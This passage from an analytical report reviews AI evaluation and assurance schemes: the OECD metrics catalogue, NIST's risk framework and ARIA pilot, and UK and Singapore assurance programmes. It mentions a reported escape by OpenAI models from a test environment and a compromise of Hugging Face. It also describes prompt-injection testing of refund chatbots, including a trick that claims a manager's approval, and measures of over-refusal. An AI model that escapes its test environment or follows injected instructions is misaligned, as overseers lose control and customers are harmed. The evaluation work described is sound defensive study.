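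The formula can also make a weak system look strong. Suppose testers take 100 pictures that a classifier labels correctly and attack each one in ten different ways. Exactly one attack works on each of 50 pictures, and none works on the other 50. The attack success rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, yet an attacker who can try all ten attacks will fool the classifier on half the pictures. Robust accuracy, the metric on the RobustBench leaderboard, avoids this by counting a picture as a failure if any attack works.

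The entry also gives bad advice by listing gradient masking as a way to strengthen a model. Masking may only hide the information that many attacks rely on, as in the network with near-zero gradients that Croce and Hein tested.

Other robustness entries are less informative. The entry for stability links to a software library that includes ImageNet-C, the test with artificial fog and blur, but gives no formula. It describes stability as a core indicator of robustness, although ISO/IEC treat the two as separate properties. Its linked use case is about constraint problems, a computer science topic with no obvious connection to the metric.

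The OECD also lists mean reciprocal rank under robustness and fairness. This search engine metric averages 1 ÷ the position of the first correct result across searches. If the first correct result comes first, second and fourth in three searches, the score is (1 + ½ + ¼) ÷ 3, or 0.58. The entry justifies the robustness label on the grounds that a sudden fall in the score could reveal trouble with new kinds of input, but that reasoning would make every performance measure a robustness metric.

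### What the OECD checks

The OECD states in its FAQ that its staff, the Secretariat, vet submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But it also states in a disclaimer on the same page that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

The two statements are compatible if the Secretariat checks how an entry describes a tool but doesn't test the tool itself. Recent entries fit this reading. Their descriptions are short and factual, and several include warnings. One notes that OWASP, a security organisation, has not endorsed an unofficial checklist based on its list of risks. Another notes that a Korean record-keeping product is at an early stage and does not certify compliance with the law. None of the 20 newest descriptions mentions a test by anyone other than the tool's makers.

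Companies have an incentive to present a listing in the catalogue as an endorsement. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of its products and then called them "approved tools". A buyer who read only the announcement could easily think the OECD had vouched for their quality.

### What happened to Papers with Code

The OECD also drew metrics from Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018 that linked machine-learning papers to their software and test results. ChatGPT labelled some of these entries too. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera.

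Coursera adds that its data remain publicly available, but this seems only partly true. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that some information cannot be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links between papers and independent versions of their code. Those links matter for a catalogue of metrics because they let users check whether anyone else had computed the same metric.

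The OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still described Papers with Code as a current source in April 2026, nine months after the site closed. A month later, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face relaunched it. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the new version had about 3,000 test results after its first week and uses AI to label papers and find their results. The OECD could draw on the site again, but it would be using one AI model to label metrics that another had already labelled.

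### The World Privacy Forum's review

The strongest criticism of the catalogue comes from the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) looked for three contested methods in guidance and software that governments and international bodies use to manage AI. These were the four-fifths rule, which is a test for discrimination, and SHAP and LIME, which are techniques for explaining a model's decisions.

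More than 38% of the tools they reviewed mentioned, recommended or used at least one of the three. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* gives the number of tools reviewed as 18, so the figure corresponds to seven. Andrews describes these tools as having critical flaws, which is stronger than the evidence, because a passing mention was enough for a tool to count. One Indian policy paper referred only briefly to SHAP and LIME, and Kaye did not know how much a reference to the four-fifths rule affected a method from Singapore's central bank.

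Kaye and Dixon also found 15 entries in the OECD catalogue that used or referred to these methods: nine for SHAP, three for LIME and three for the four-fifths rule. That would be less than 2% of the 938 tools listed two years later. But they searched for only three methods, so the count doesn't show how many entries have other faults.

Dixon helped to create the catalogue, and the OECD accepted much of the criticism. Karine Perset, who leads its work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any of them. Perset added that the OECD was working on a way for people to report problems. Two years after the review, the catalogue's list of metrics still described SHAP as "theoretically sound" and included LIME, with no warning about either.

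### Why the four-fifths rule misleads outside US hiring

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines on hiring published in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discrimination if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, and the employer fails the test.

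Even in US hiring, the rule is only a first check. In 2023 the head of the agency that enforces employment discrimination law warned employers not to rely on it alone, because smaller gaps can also be unlawful. These invented examples show how the ratio can mislead:

| Decision | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at a small firm | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails |
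| Hiring at a large firm | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Passes |
| Loans approved | 98% | 90% | 0.92 | Passes |
| The same loans, counted as refusals | 2% | 10% | 0.20 | Fails |

The small firm fails because of a gap that could easily be chance, while the large firm passes even though its gap, at about 13 standard errors, is almost certainly not chance.

The loan example shows a problem with applying the rule outside hiring. Hiring has an obvious outcome to count, but a bank could count either approvals or refusals. Customers in group B are five times as likely to be refused a loan, yet the bank passes if its software counts approvals. The 80% threshold also reflects how US agencies enforce US employment law, so a bank in another country can't use the test to determine whether it complies with that country's law.

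The rule can also miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and hires 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The hiring rate is 40% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so the employer passes on both sex and race. But it hired Black women at only 60% of the rate for Black men. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

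Kaye and Dixon worry most that software hides all this from its users. Programmers have built the 80% threshold into widely used packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, and someone who sees only a "pass" may not know where the threshold came from.

### How SHAP and LIME can give misleading explanations

SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and its score for one applicant depends on what it knows:

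| What the model knows | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 50 |
| Income only | 70 |
| Debt only | 60 |
| Income and debt | 90 |

SHAP credits each input with its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after debt, so its average is 25. Debt adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so its average is 15. The two averages add up to the full 40-point rise.

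Now suppose the bank also records how much tax the applicant paid, which adds no information beyond income. The score is still 90, but income and tax now share credit and get about 11.7 points each, while debt gets 16.7. Debt is now the most important factor, although the applicant hasn't changed. This is the kind of problem behind Kaye and Dixon's objection that the explanation depends on which inputs the modeller chooses to count.

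LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The alterations are random, so a second run on the same case can give a different explanation. Using more copies reduces this variation, but a linear formula may still describe a complicated model poorly.

Both methods usually explain a single decision rather than the whole model, and both can be manipulated. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the scores meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular, which is a reason to be cautious about a catalogue that selects software by popularity.

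Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers disagree about how useful SHAP and LIME are in practice. A developer looking for the cause of a strange result may get a useful hint from SHAP. A bank would take a much greater risk if it gave an applicant the factor with the highest SHAP score as the reason for a refusal. The OECD can therefore keep both methods in the catalogue, but it should warn users about their limits.

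### Which kinds of tool are scarce

Papademas and colleagues found that transparency was the most common objective among the catalogue's tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explaining decisions, digital security or environmental impact, and educational tools were the rarest type. The catalogue also listed 24 certification schemes and quality marks. These mostly covered the testing and operation of finished systems, with much less on planning and data collection, where some problems are cheaper to fix.

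These results depend on the OECD's labels, which Papademas and colleagues did not check. If a search-engine metric can count as a robustness metric, loose labelling may explain part of the high count of robustness tools. Counting tools also gives a beginner's script the same weight as a major benchmark, so a category with few tools may still be well covered.

The shortage of security tools may be easing. About eight of the 20 newest entries in November 2026 concerned security, including version 1.0 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark and a checklist for AI agents. None was mainly about explaining decisions or reducing energy use. But a month of uploads is a small sample, and AI agents have made security a more pressing concern.

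A survey that didn't rely on the OECD's labels found a different kind of gap. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who do such work or build tools for it. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit:

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards and principles | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
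| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 |
| Getting access to a company's data or models | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

Setting standards and analysing performance account for nearly three-quarters of the total. The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. A table in the paper gives slightly higher counts. Only 8% of the tools for standards included any code or data. Many were statements of principle, which don't specify what an auditor should measure.

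The interviews suggest that more software would not solve the auditors' biggest problems. They often lacked access to the systems they wanted to examine, and one said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". A law could require people to share that data, which a catalogue of tools cannot do. Many auditors adapted existing tools or wrote their own because nothing suitable existed.

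The survey has its own limitations. Ojewale and colleagues found interviewees largely through their own contacts, 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, and their searches found mainly English-language tools. They finished collecting tools in September 2023, before most of today's AI agents existed. A later talk on the survey, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, covers more than 400 tools and adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. Tests in six languages showed that language models' performance could vary considerably from one language to another.

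### Using the catalogue to choose a tool

The catalogue is most useful to people who know what their problem is but not who has worked on it. A shop worried that customers might trick its refund chatbot could find the Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, added in November 2026. This free software runs five attacks on a mock support agent, with no defence and with each of four defences, on three models. It uses the agent's records to distinguish attacks that the agent merely reacted to from those that did harm. Building a similar tool could take the shop weeks.

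The listing is not evidence that the software works, or that its results would hold for the shop's own chatbot. To test whether the software works, the shop can plant wrong refunds in a set of records and see whether the software finds them all. To learn whether the results hold for its chatbot, the shop would have to run the attacks on that chatbot, using the shop's refund policy and order system.

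Kaye and Dixon want catalogue hosts to do more of this work. They propose that each entry include the situations the tool suits, evidence of its validity, user reviews and who paid for it. Perset's objection that the OECD can't vet everything is fair. If testing a tool took two working days, one person would need about eight years to test 938. Adding warnings to entries that use methods with well-known problems would take far less time, and Kaye and Dixon have already identified 15.

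## The NIST risk framework and its field tests

A company that finds a suitable tool in the OECD catalogue still has to decide which risks to measure and what to do about the results. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a guide to those decisions. The framework is voluntary, applies to any kind of AI system and has four functions:

| Function | What an organisation does | For the refund chatbot |
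|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and decides who is responsible | Names the manager who can switch the chatbot off |
| Map | Describes the system's purpose, its users and the harms it might cause | Lists wrong refunds, leaked bank details and customers who can't reach a clerk |
| Measure | Chooses tests and metrics for those risks and records the results | Counts wrong refunds per 1,000 requests |
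| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first and plans for failures | Sends every refund above $100 to a clerk |

Govern applies at every stage. The other three often repeat, for instance when testers discover a harm that nobody listed under Map.

### What Measure asks an organisation to document

Under Measure, an organisation examines its system for the qualities that NIST associates with trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. The function has more than 20 numbered items, including these:

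| Item | What the organisation documents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Its metrics for the most significant risks, and any risks it will not or cannot measure |
| 2.1 | The test sets, metrics and tools it used |
| 2.5 | Evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and the limits of that evidence |
| 2.6 | Safety risks, and whether the remaining risk is within its own tolerance |
| 2.13 | How well its metrics and testing procedures worked |

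Item 1.1 allows an organisation to leave a risk unmeasured as long as it records the gap. For example, the shop could record that it has no reliable way to count customers who gave up after a wrong refusal. That record would be useful to an auditor, but an organisation could also leave its worst risks unmeasured and still follow the framework.

NIST's suggestions for carrying out the items are more concrete. For item 2.6, EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from an American privacy group, lists stress tests, several error metrics and tests under conditions similar to past incidents. For example, if a customer once got a refund from the shop's AI system by claiming that a manager had approved it, the shop would try that trick on each new version of the system. The guidance on item 2.13, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.13* reproduces, warns that people can oversimplify metrics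 or game them.

None of these items includes a pass mark. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate because that depends on the use, the industry and the law. When it outlined a proposed standard for testing AI in July 2025, NIST also said that methods are changing too quickly for detailed rules. TechNet (2025), a technology executives' group whose members would have had to meet any stricter rules, welcomed that approach.

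The list of qualities may also change. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The framework's Measure function has separate items on bias and environmental impact, so the revision could affect what organisations measure as well as the wording.

NIST also runs an online Metrology Center that links specific metrics and tools to the framework's qualities. Like the OECD, it doesn't vouch for what it lists. The centre now uses "SI" instead of "AI". In a November bulletin, NIST (2026) expands this as "Super Intelligence", though the term also covers ordinary AI systems.

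### Three kinds of test in the ARIA pilot

In 2024, NIST began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to measure AI systems in realistic use. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) explains why the programme combines three kinds of test. Model testing, which uses scripted prompts, is the easiest to scale but can't show how people use or interpret the answers. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible but not whether it happens in ordinary use. Field testing, in which people use a system for everyday tasks, can show what they encounter.

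Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in NIST AI 700-2. All were built on language models. The three scenarios were harmless substitutes for more serious risks:

| Scenario | The chatbot's task | Risk it stands for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private or dangerous information | 3 |
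| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit a person's diet | Harm from personalisation, such as bias | 8 |
| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | Confident false statements | 5 |

One scripted prompt asked for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications fail, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chose their own series, meal or trip, then filled in a questionnaire.

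The pilot counted a violation both when an application released forbidden information and when it withheld permitted information. A chatbot that refused everything would therefore do badly, though it would get a top grade on AILuminate. It is less clear that the substitutes work, because a chatbot that does not reveal the ending of *Friends* may still not protect a customer's bank details.

Seven annotators judged 508 conversations. In the uncalibrated results reported by NIST (2025), they found a violation in 185 judgments, found none in 445, and couldn't decide in 111. Violations made up 29% of the definite judgments in those results, but 18% in a smaller, calibrated set.

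### How CoRIx combines the results

The Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) turns these judgments into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It uses a measurement tree, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as a metric in which each level summarises the level below. A reader can trace the overall score back to individual answers.

In Pathfinder's red teaming, the annotators' items averaged 3.52 and the red teamers' own ratings averaged 2.24, for a mean of 2.88. The same procedure gave 2.36 for field testing. Model testing, which had no human users to question, scored 0.72. Pathfinder's overall score is the highest of the three, 2.88.

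| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
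| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Like Eticas's grades, the overall score depends on the worst result, so errors in the estimates tend to make it too high. If all three kinds of test had a true score of 3 and each estimate was typically off by 1, the highest estimate would average about 3.8.

Application B's overall score of 4.29, which comes from field testing, is due more to unhelpful answers than to leaked spoilers. Users gave it 0, the best possible score, for not revealing spoilers, but 5 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction.

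Application C's score of 6.30 comes entirely from a script of eight prompts, while people planning real meals gave it much better ratings. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators spotted, the application performs poorly on automated prompts, or the prompts don't resemble real meal planning. The first would be the most worrying, because a person newly diagnosed with coeliac disease might not notice gluten in a recipe.

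### Weaknesses in the pilot

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank language models. The scores have no confidence intervals, some come from small samples, and each of the three applications had a different task. NIST also matched its questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after testing, gave the questions equal weight, and has not yet formally validated the index.

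Another problem is that the choice between median and mean can change an application's overall score. CoRIx uses the median of the field testers' five questionnaire scores, which is 5.00 for application B, while the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would lower B's field score to 3.46. Its overall score would then be determined by red teaming and fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

Second, some scores are suspiciously similar. In the superfluous information category, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. The category had only 65 annotations in the whole pilot. Such close agreement is unlikely if annotators judged each application separately, so these scores probably don't help distinguish the applications.

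NIST had also suggested field tests with several thousand people for the full programme, but only 19 field testers contributed ratings in the pilot. A harm that none of the 19 experienced could still affect up to about 15% of users, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. CoRIx was meant to cover ten dimensions, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, but the pilot scored only validity and reliability.

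NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the tests for oversight or certification. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. Later versions are supposed to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

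### TEVV-Athlon's four stages

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released in August, sets out a method for designing such an evaluation. TEVV is NIST's term for the test, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems. An organisation using the framework puts its system through several "Events", such as a red-team session, and uses "Tools", such as a questionnaire, to collect data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure.

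Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. The shop might apply them to its refund chatbot as follows, with invented results:

| Stage | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Asks whether the chatbot can pay refunds under $100 without a clerk |
| Define and construct | Chooses accuracy and resistance to tricks as Blocks; plans 600 scripted requests and 50 attempts to trick the chatbot; writes software to compare each payment with its policy |
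| Apply and measure | Finds 3 wrong decisions in the 600 requests and 4 successful tricks in the 50 attempts |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Works out what the results support and what it didn't test |

The error rate on ordinary requests was 0.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.2% to 1.5%. Attempts to trick the chatbot succeeded 8% of the time, with an interval of 3% to 19%. The shop could reasonably let the chatbot handle small refunds while limiting how many each customer can claim, but it still wouldn't know how the chatbot handles requests in Spanish.

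Marks, a risk consultant, likes the lack of a standard list of tests. Organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without learning whether they assessed the right risk. The draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. The draft recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use.

This flexibility makes results harder to compare. A second tester might use gentler tricks on the same chatbot and report a success rate of 1%, and a buyer who saw only the two rates could not tell that they came from the same chatbot. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

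### AITE's hidden test data

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to compare AI models. Data providers give NIST a dataset and a task that developers haven't seen, which reduces the risk of contamination. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores.

The programme began with three image tests and one unnamed example model. The tasks and trial counts come from NIST's *AITE Overview*, and the scores come from its *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better.

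| Test | Question | Trials | Metric | Score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Does a chart from a tiny electronic device show two dots, one or none? | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genome variants | Are all the genetic variants listed for this region correct? | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Do three video frames show an emergency? | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

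The two error rates are for false alarms and missed cases. Guessing by coin toss would average 0.5 on the genome test, so the example model did worse than chance, and given the interval, bad luck is probably not the reason. Reversing all its answers would have improved its score to 0.439.

The other two scores are harder to judge without a reference point. On the quantum test, a model that always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third would score 0.22 under the usual definition of mean squared error, which is better than the example model's score. The public safety score depends on the weights. If missed emergencies had a weight of 0.05, a model that always answered "no" would score 0.05 and beat the example model while missing every emergency. NIST could help readers by printing the score of a simple guess next to each result.

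NIST plans to expand its testing to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields in four phases. NIST (2026) gives no dates for them, and the first will add very few tests and models. For now, NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting scores to carry over to new data and tasks. None of the tests concerns customer service, but a group of retailers could offer NIST a hidden set of refund requests and learn how the leading models handle them.

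Because the test data are hidden, outsiders can't check the answer keys for mistakes. The current tests also measure only how well a model interprets images. PYMNTS notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the website Hugging Face, which is the sort of behaviour AITE would not detect.

### Whether the framework needs thresholds

Critics object that voluntary frameworks can't separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose two shops test the same chatbot and find that it gets 0.5% of refunds wrong. One tolerates 0.1% and rejects it, while the other tolerates 5% and launches it. Both have followed NIST's framework, so knowing that a shop follows it tells a customer little about whether its chatbot is safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people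 shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on trust in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

The usual reply is that thresholds depend on use. An error rate of 0.5% may be acceptable for five-dollar refunds but not for doses of medicine. This is a good argument against a single threshold for all AI systems, but not against separate ones for refunds and medicine. For driverless taxis, the crash rate of human drivers is an obvious threshold. NIST could also let each organisation set its own threshold but ask it to do so before testing, as in ISO/IEC's draft on robustness, and to publish it with the results. Customers could then see whether one company tolerates fifty times as many errors as another.

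A better argument for waiting is that some of the measurements aren't ready. With a CoRIx pass mark of 4, application B would fail if NIST used the median of the testers' answers and pass if it used the mean. With a pass mark of 5, application C would fail because of eight scripted prompts, despite its much better results with real users. But this argument doesn't apply to thresholds for simple counts such as wrong refunds, which the shop can already measure well.

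Publishing the tests also matters. The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether it has thresholds, let alone whether they are sensible. NIST's documents are at least public, so outsiders can criticise them on both points.

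## Assurance programmes in the United Kingdom and Singapore

A company that follows NIST's framework can test its own system and judge its own results, so its customers have to trust its account. The British and Singaporean governments both promote assurance by third-party evaluators, firms that neither built nor run the system they test. Britain has concentrated on the evaluators and Singapore on the tests. Both programmes are voluntary, and neither has a pass mark.

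### The British portfolio and roadmap

The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, which the British government opened in 2023 with the trade body techUK, is an online collection of case studies. In each one, an organisation explains how it checked an AI system. The government distinguishes eight techniques:

| Technique | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What effects might the system have on people? |
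| Impact evaluation | What effects has it had? |
| Bias audit | Does it treat some groups unfairly? |
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation follow the law and its own policies? |
| Certification | Will an independent body attest that it meets a standard? |
| Conformity assessment | Does a product meet the stated requirements before it goes on sale? |
| Performance testing | How does it score against set measures? |
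| Formal verification | Can mathematics prove that it meets a specification? |

Organisations write the case studies themselves, and the government doesn't endorse them. A hospital could use the portfolio to learn what a bias audit involves, but not to find out which auditors are good.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned to the auditors in September 2025. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British assurance market, with about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. Firms that assess other organisations' systems are a fairly small part of it. The roadmap names four problems:

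| Problem | What goes wrong | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Customers can't tell good assurance from bad | A consortium to develop the profession |
| Skills | Few people know machine learning, law and standards | A framework of the skills assessors need |
| Information access | Clients withhold data and models, often to protect trade secrets | A list of what assessors need to see |
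| Innovation | Assessors and developers do little research together | An £11 million fund |

All four are mainly supply problems. An earlier market study by the UK government also found weak demand, because many potential customers don't understand the risks of AI or what assurance would do for them. In a voluntary market, weak demand may be the bigger obstacle. The two documents also give different estimates of the market's potential in 2035, £18.8 billion in the roadmap and £6.53 billion in the earlier study. Reaching the first figure would take growth of about 30% a year from 2024, and the second about 18%.

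The roadmap's evidence that some assurance tools are poor is weak. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review for the claim that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics, but the review counted any tool that mentioned a contested method. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British public bodies, recommends two of the contested methods, SHAP and LIME, for explaining a system's outputs.

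To raise the quality of assurance, DSIT considered certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because the market and its technical standards aren't mature enough for the other two. Certification can also be slow. It took six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, a scheme for security products, and an AI developer may replace a model in that time. But a qualified assessor can still choose a poor test, and DSIT's plans don't include certifying AI products, so a customer might learn that an assessor is qualified without learning whether the system is any good.

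### The consortium and the Centre for AI Measurement

The government launched the consortium in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS describes its task as developing the industry's "professional infrastructure". Under the roadmap, it was to help with the skills framework and work out what information assessors need. BCS was already calling for a register of AI assurance professionals, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether a register is the best way to improve quality.

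Most of the money has gone into measurement research. DSIT's contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) awards £10.5 million before tax, without open competition, to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, for the four years from April 2026. NPL must set up the Centre, research performance measures for highly capable AI systems, help companies validate new assurance products, and share what it learns.

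The Centre is part of the innovation fund, which NPL says it will deliver on. The Centre's contract is worth almost as much as the £11 million that the roadmap promised for the whole fund. Unless the government has added money, companies will have to get most of the fund's support through the Centre. The contract comes to about £2.6 million a year, which is modest for research meant to support a billion-pound industry.

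NPL ran a call for evidence from September to 9 October 2026. Crick explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) that the answers will help determine which testing problems the Centre tackles first. The Centre officially launched on 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists talks on moving from frameworks to measurement protocols, which are procedures precise enough for different laboratories to get comparable results.

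NPL also aims to measure the real effects of whole systems instead of the performance of models, as Hoffmann, who heads the Centre, urges in *Getting the Measure of AI*. It may be hard to do this and still produce comparable results. The effects of a hospital's AI system, for example, depend on its staff, patients and records, so a second laboratory can't repeat the measurement as easily as it can rerun a benchmark.

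The September 2025 version of the roadmap is still current. The government that wrote it has since left office, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is now responsible for policy on AI adoption.

### AI Verify, Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Singapore's programme comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Their first product, AI Verify, combines a checklist with software. The checklist covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. A company records what it does about each one and keeps the evidence. The software tests conventional models, such as one that scores loan applicants, for fairness, explainability and robustness.

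Those tests don't suit a chatbot that answers in free text, so IMDA developed Project Moonshot for language models. IMDA describes Moonshot as free software that runs benchmarks and simulated attacks. The user connects an application, picks a risk and starts the test, and a language model marks the answers. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses GPT-4o to do the marking. GPT-4o is an old model, and a company should check its marks against human ones before relying on the score.

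IMDA released version 1.0 of its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies. The kit covers testing for five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A company identifies the risks that matter, sets its thresholds, tests the application and compares the results with the thresholds.

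The kit separates output tests from component tests. If a shop's refund chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline, an output test shows the error, and a component test shows whether the chatbot retrieved the wrong policy document or misread the right one, so the shop knows what to fix.

Ready-made tests are harder to find. The kit recommends ten public benchmarks, including AILuminate for content that is unacceptable "in Western context", but six of the ten were still in development when the kit came out, including all five that IMDA was writing for Singapore and its neighbours. The kit recommends no benchmark for bias or data leaks, because both depend too much on the application. Moonshot had also fallen behind the kit. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* still lists four risks and omits bias. IMDA has a separate governance framework for agents, which it updated with case studies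 in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

### What the pilot's testers measured

The Starter Kit draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 testing firms examined applications from 17 organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them by limited groups of users. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and 12 had a human in the loop.

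Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised for 15 of the 17 applications. Breaches of industry rules and unsafe content were concerns for nine each, and security and data leaks for three each. Testers used standard benchmarks on only five applications. They more often used data written for the application or simulated unusual cases, and human reviewers judged results for 14 applications. The benchmarks that dominate published comparisons of language models were therefore of limited use to companies testing whether their own applications worked.

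The metrics were just as specific:

| Application | Concern | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| MIND Interview's hiring tool | Unfair bias | Ratio of groups' success rates by sex, by race, and by both together |
| Standard Chartered's email writer | Lack of robustness | Similarity of drafts written from the same inputs |
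| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |
| Unique's research assistant | Irrelevant search results | Mean reciprocal rank, among others |

Some of these choices avoid problems with better-known metrics. Changi Airport directly measured refusals of harmless requests, which AILuminate does not measure. The hiring tool's combined ratios for sex and race can reveal "fairness gerrymandering" that separate ratios miss. The email writer's metric is weaker because consistent mistakes score well.

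The pilot produced no public failure rates. IMDA and the Foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. Readers can learn how the testers worked, but not whether any application was reliable or whether any company fixed a fault that its tester found. The participants wanted outside testing, so they may have been more careful than most organisations.

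The main lessons were that companies rarely had suitable test data ready, testers often had to look at intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and people had to check AI judges carefully. Separately, IMDA worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro to test the airline's search assistant. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* sets out the method so that testers of similar applications can reuse it.

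The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists the programme as still running and, like the pilot, pairing companies with testers.

### A hospital tool in both countries

Changi General Hospital in Singapore entered an application that summarises medical reports. The hospital worried mainly that the application would extract facts wrongly or recommend the wrong follow-up for a patient. Softserve, an outside technology firm, tested it on historical data.

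A British hospital with the same tool could follow the testing framework for public bodies, which lists 21 qualities to check, from accuracy of data to ease of use. It asks teams to record targets such as a maximum error rate at the planning stage, before anyone has seen a result. The rest of the comparison looks like this:

| | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
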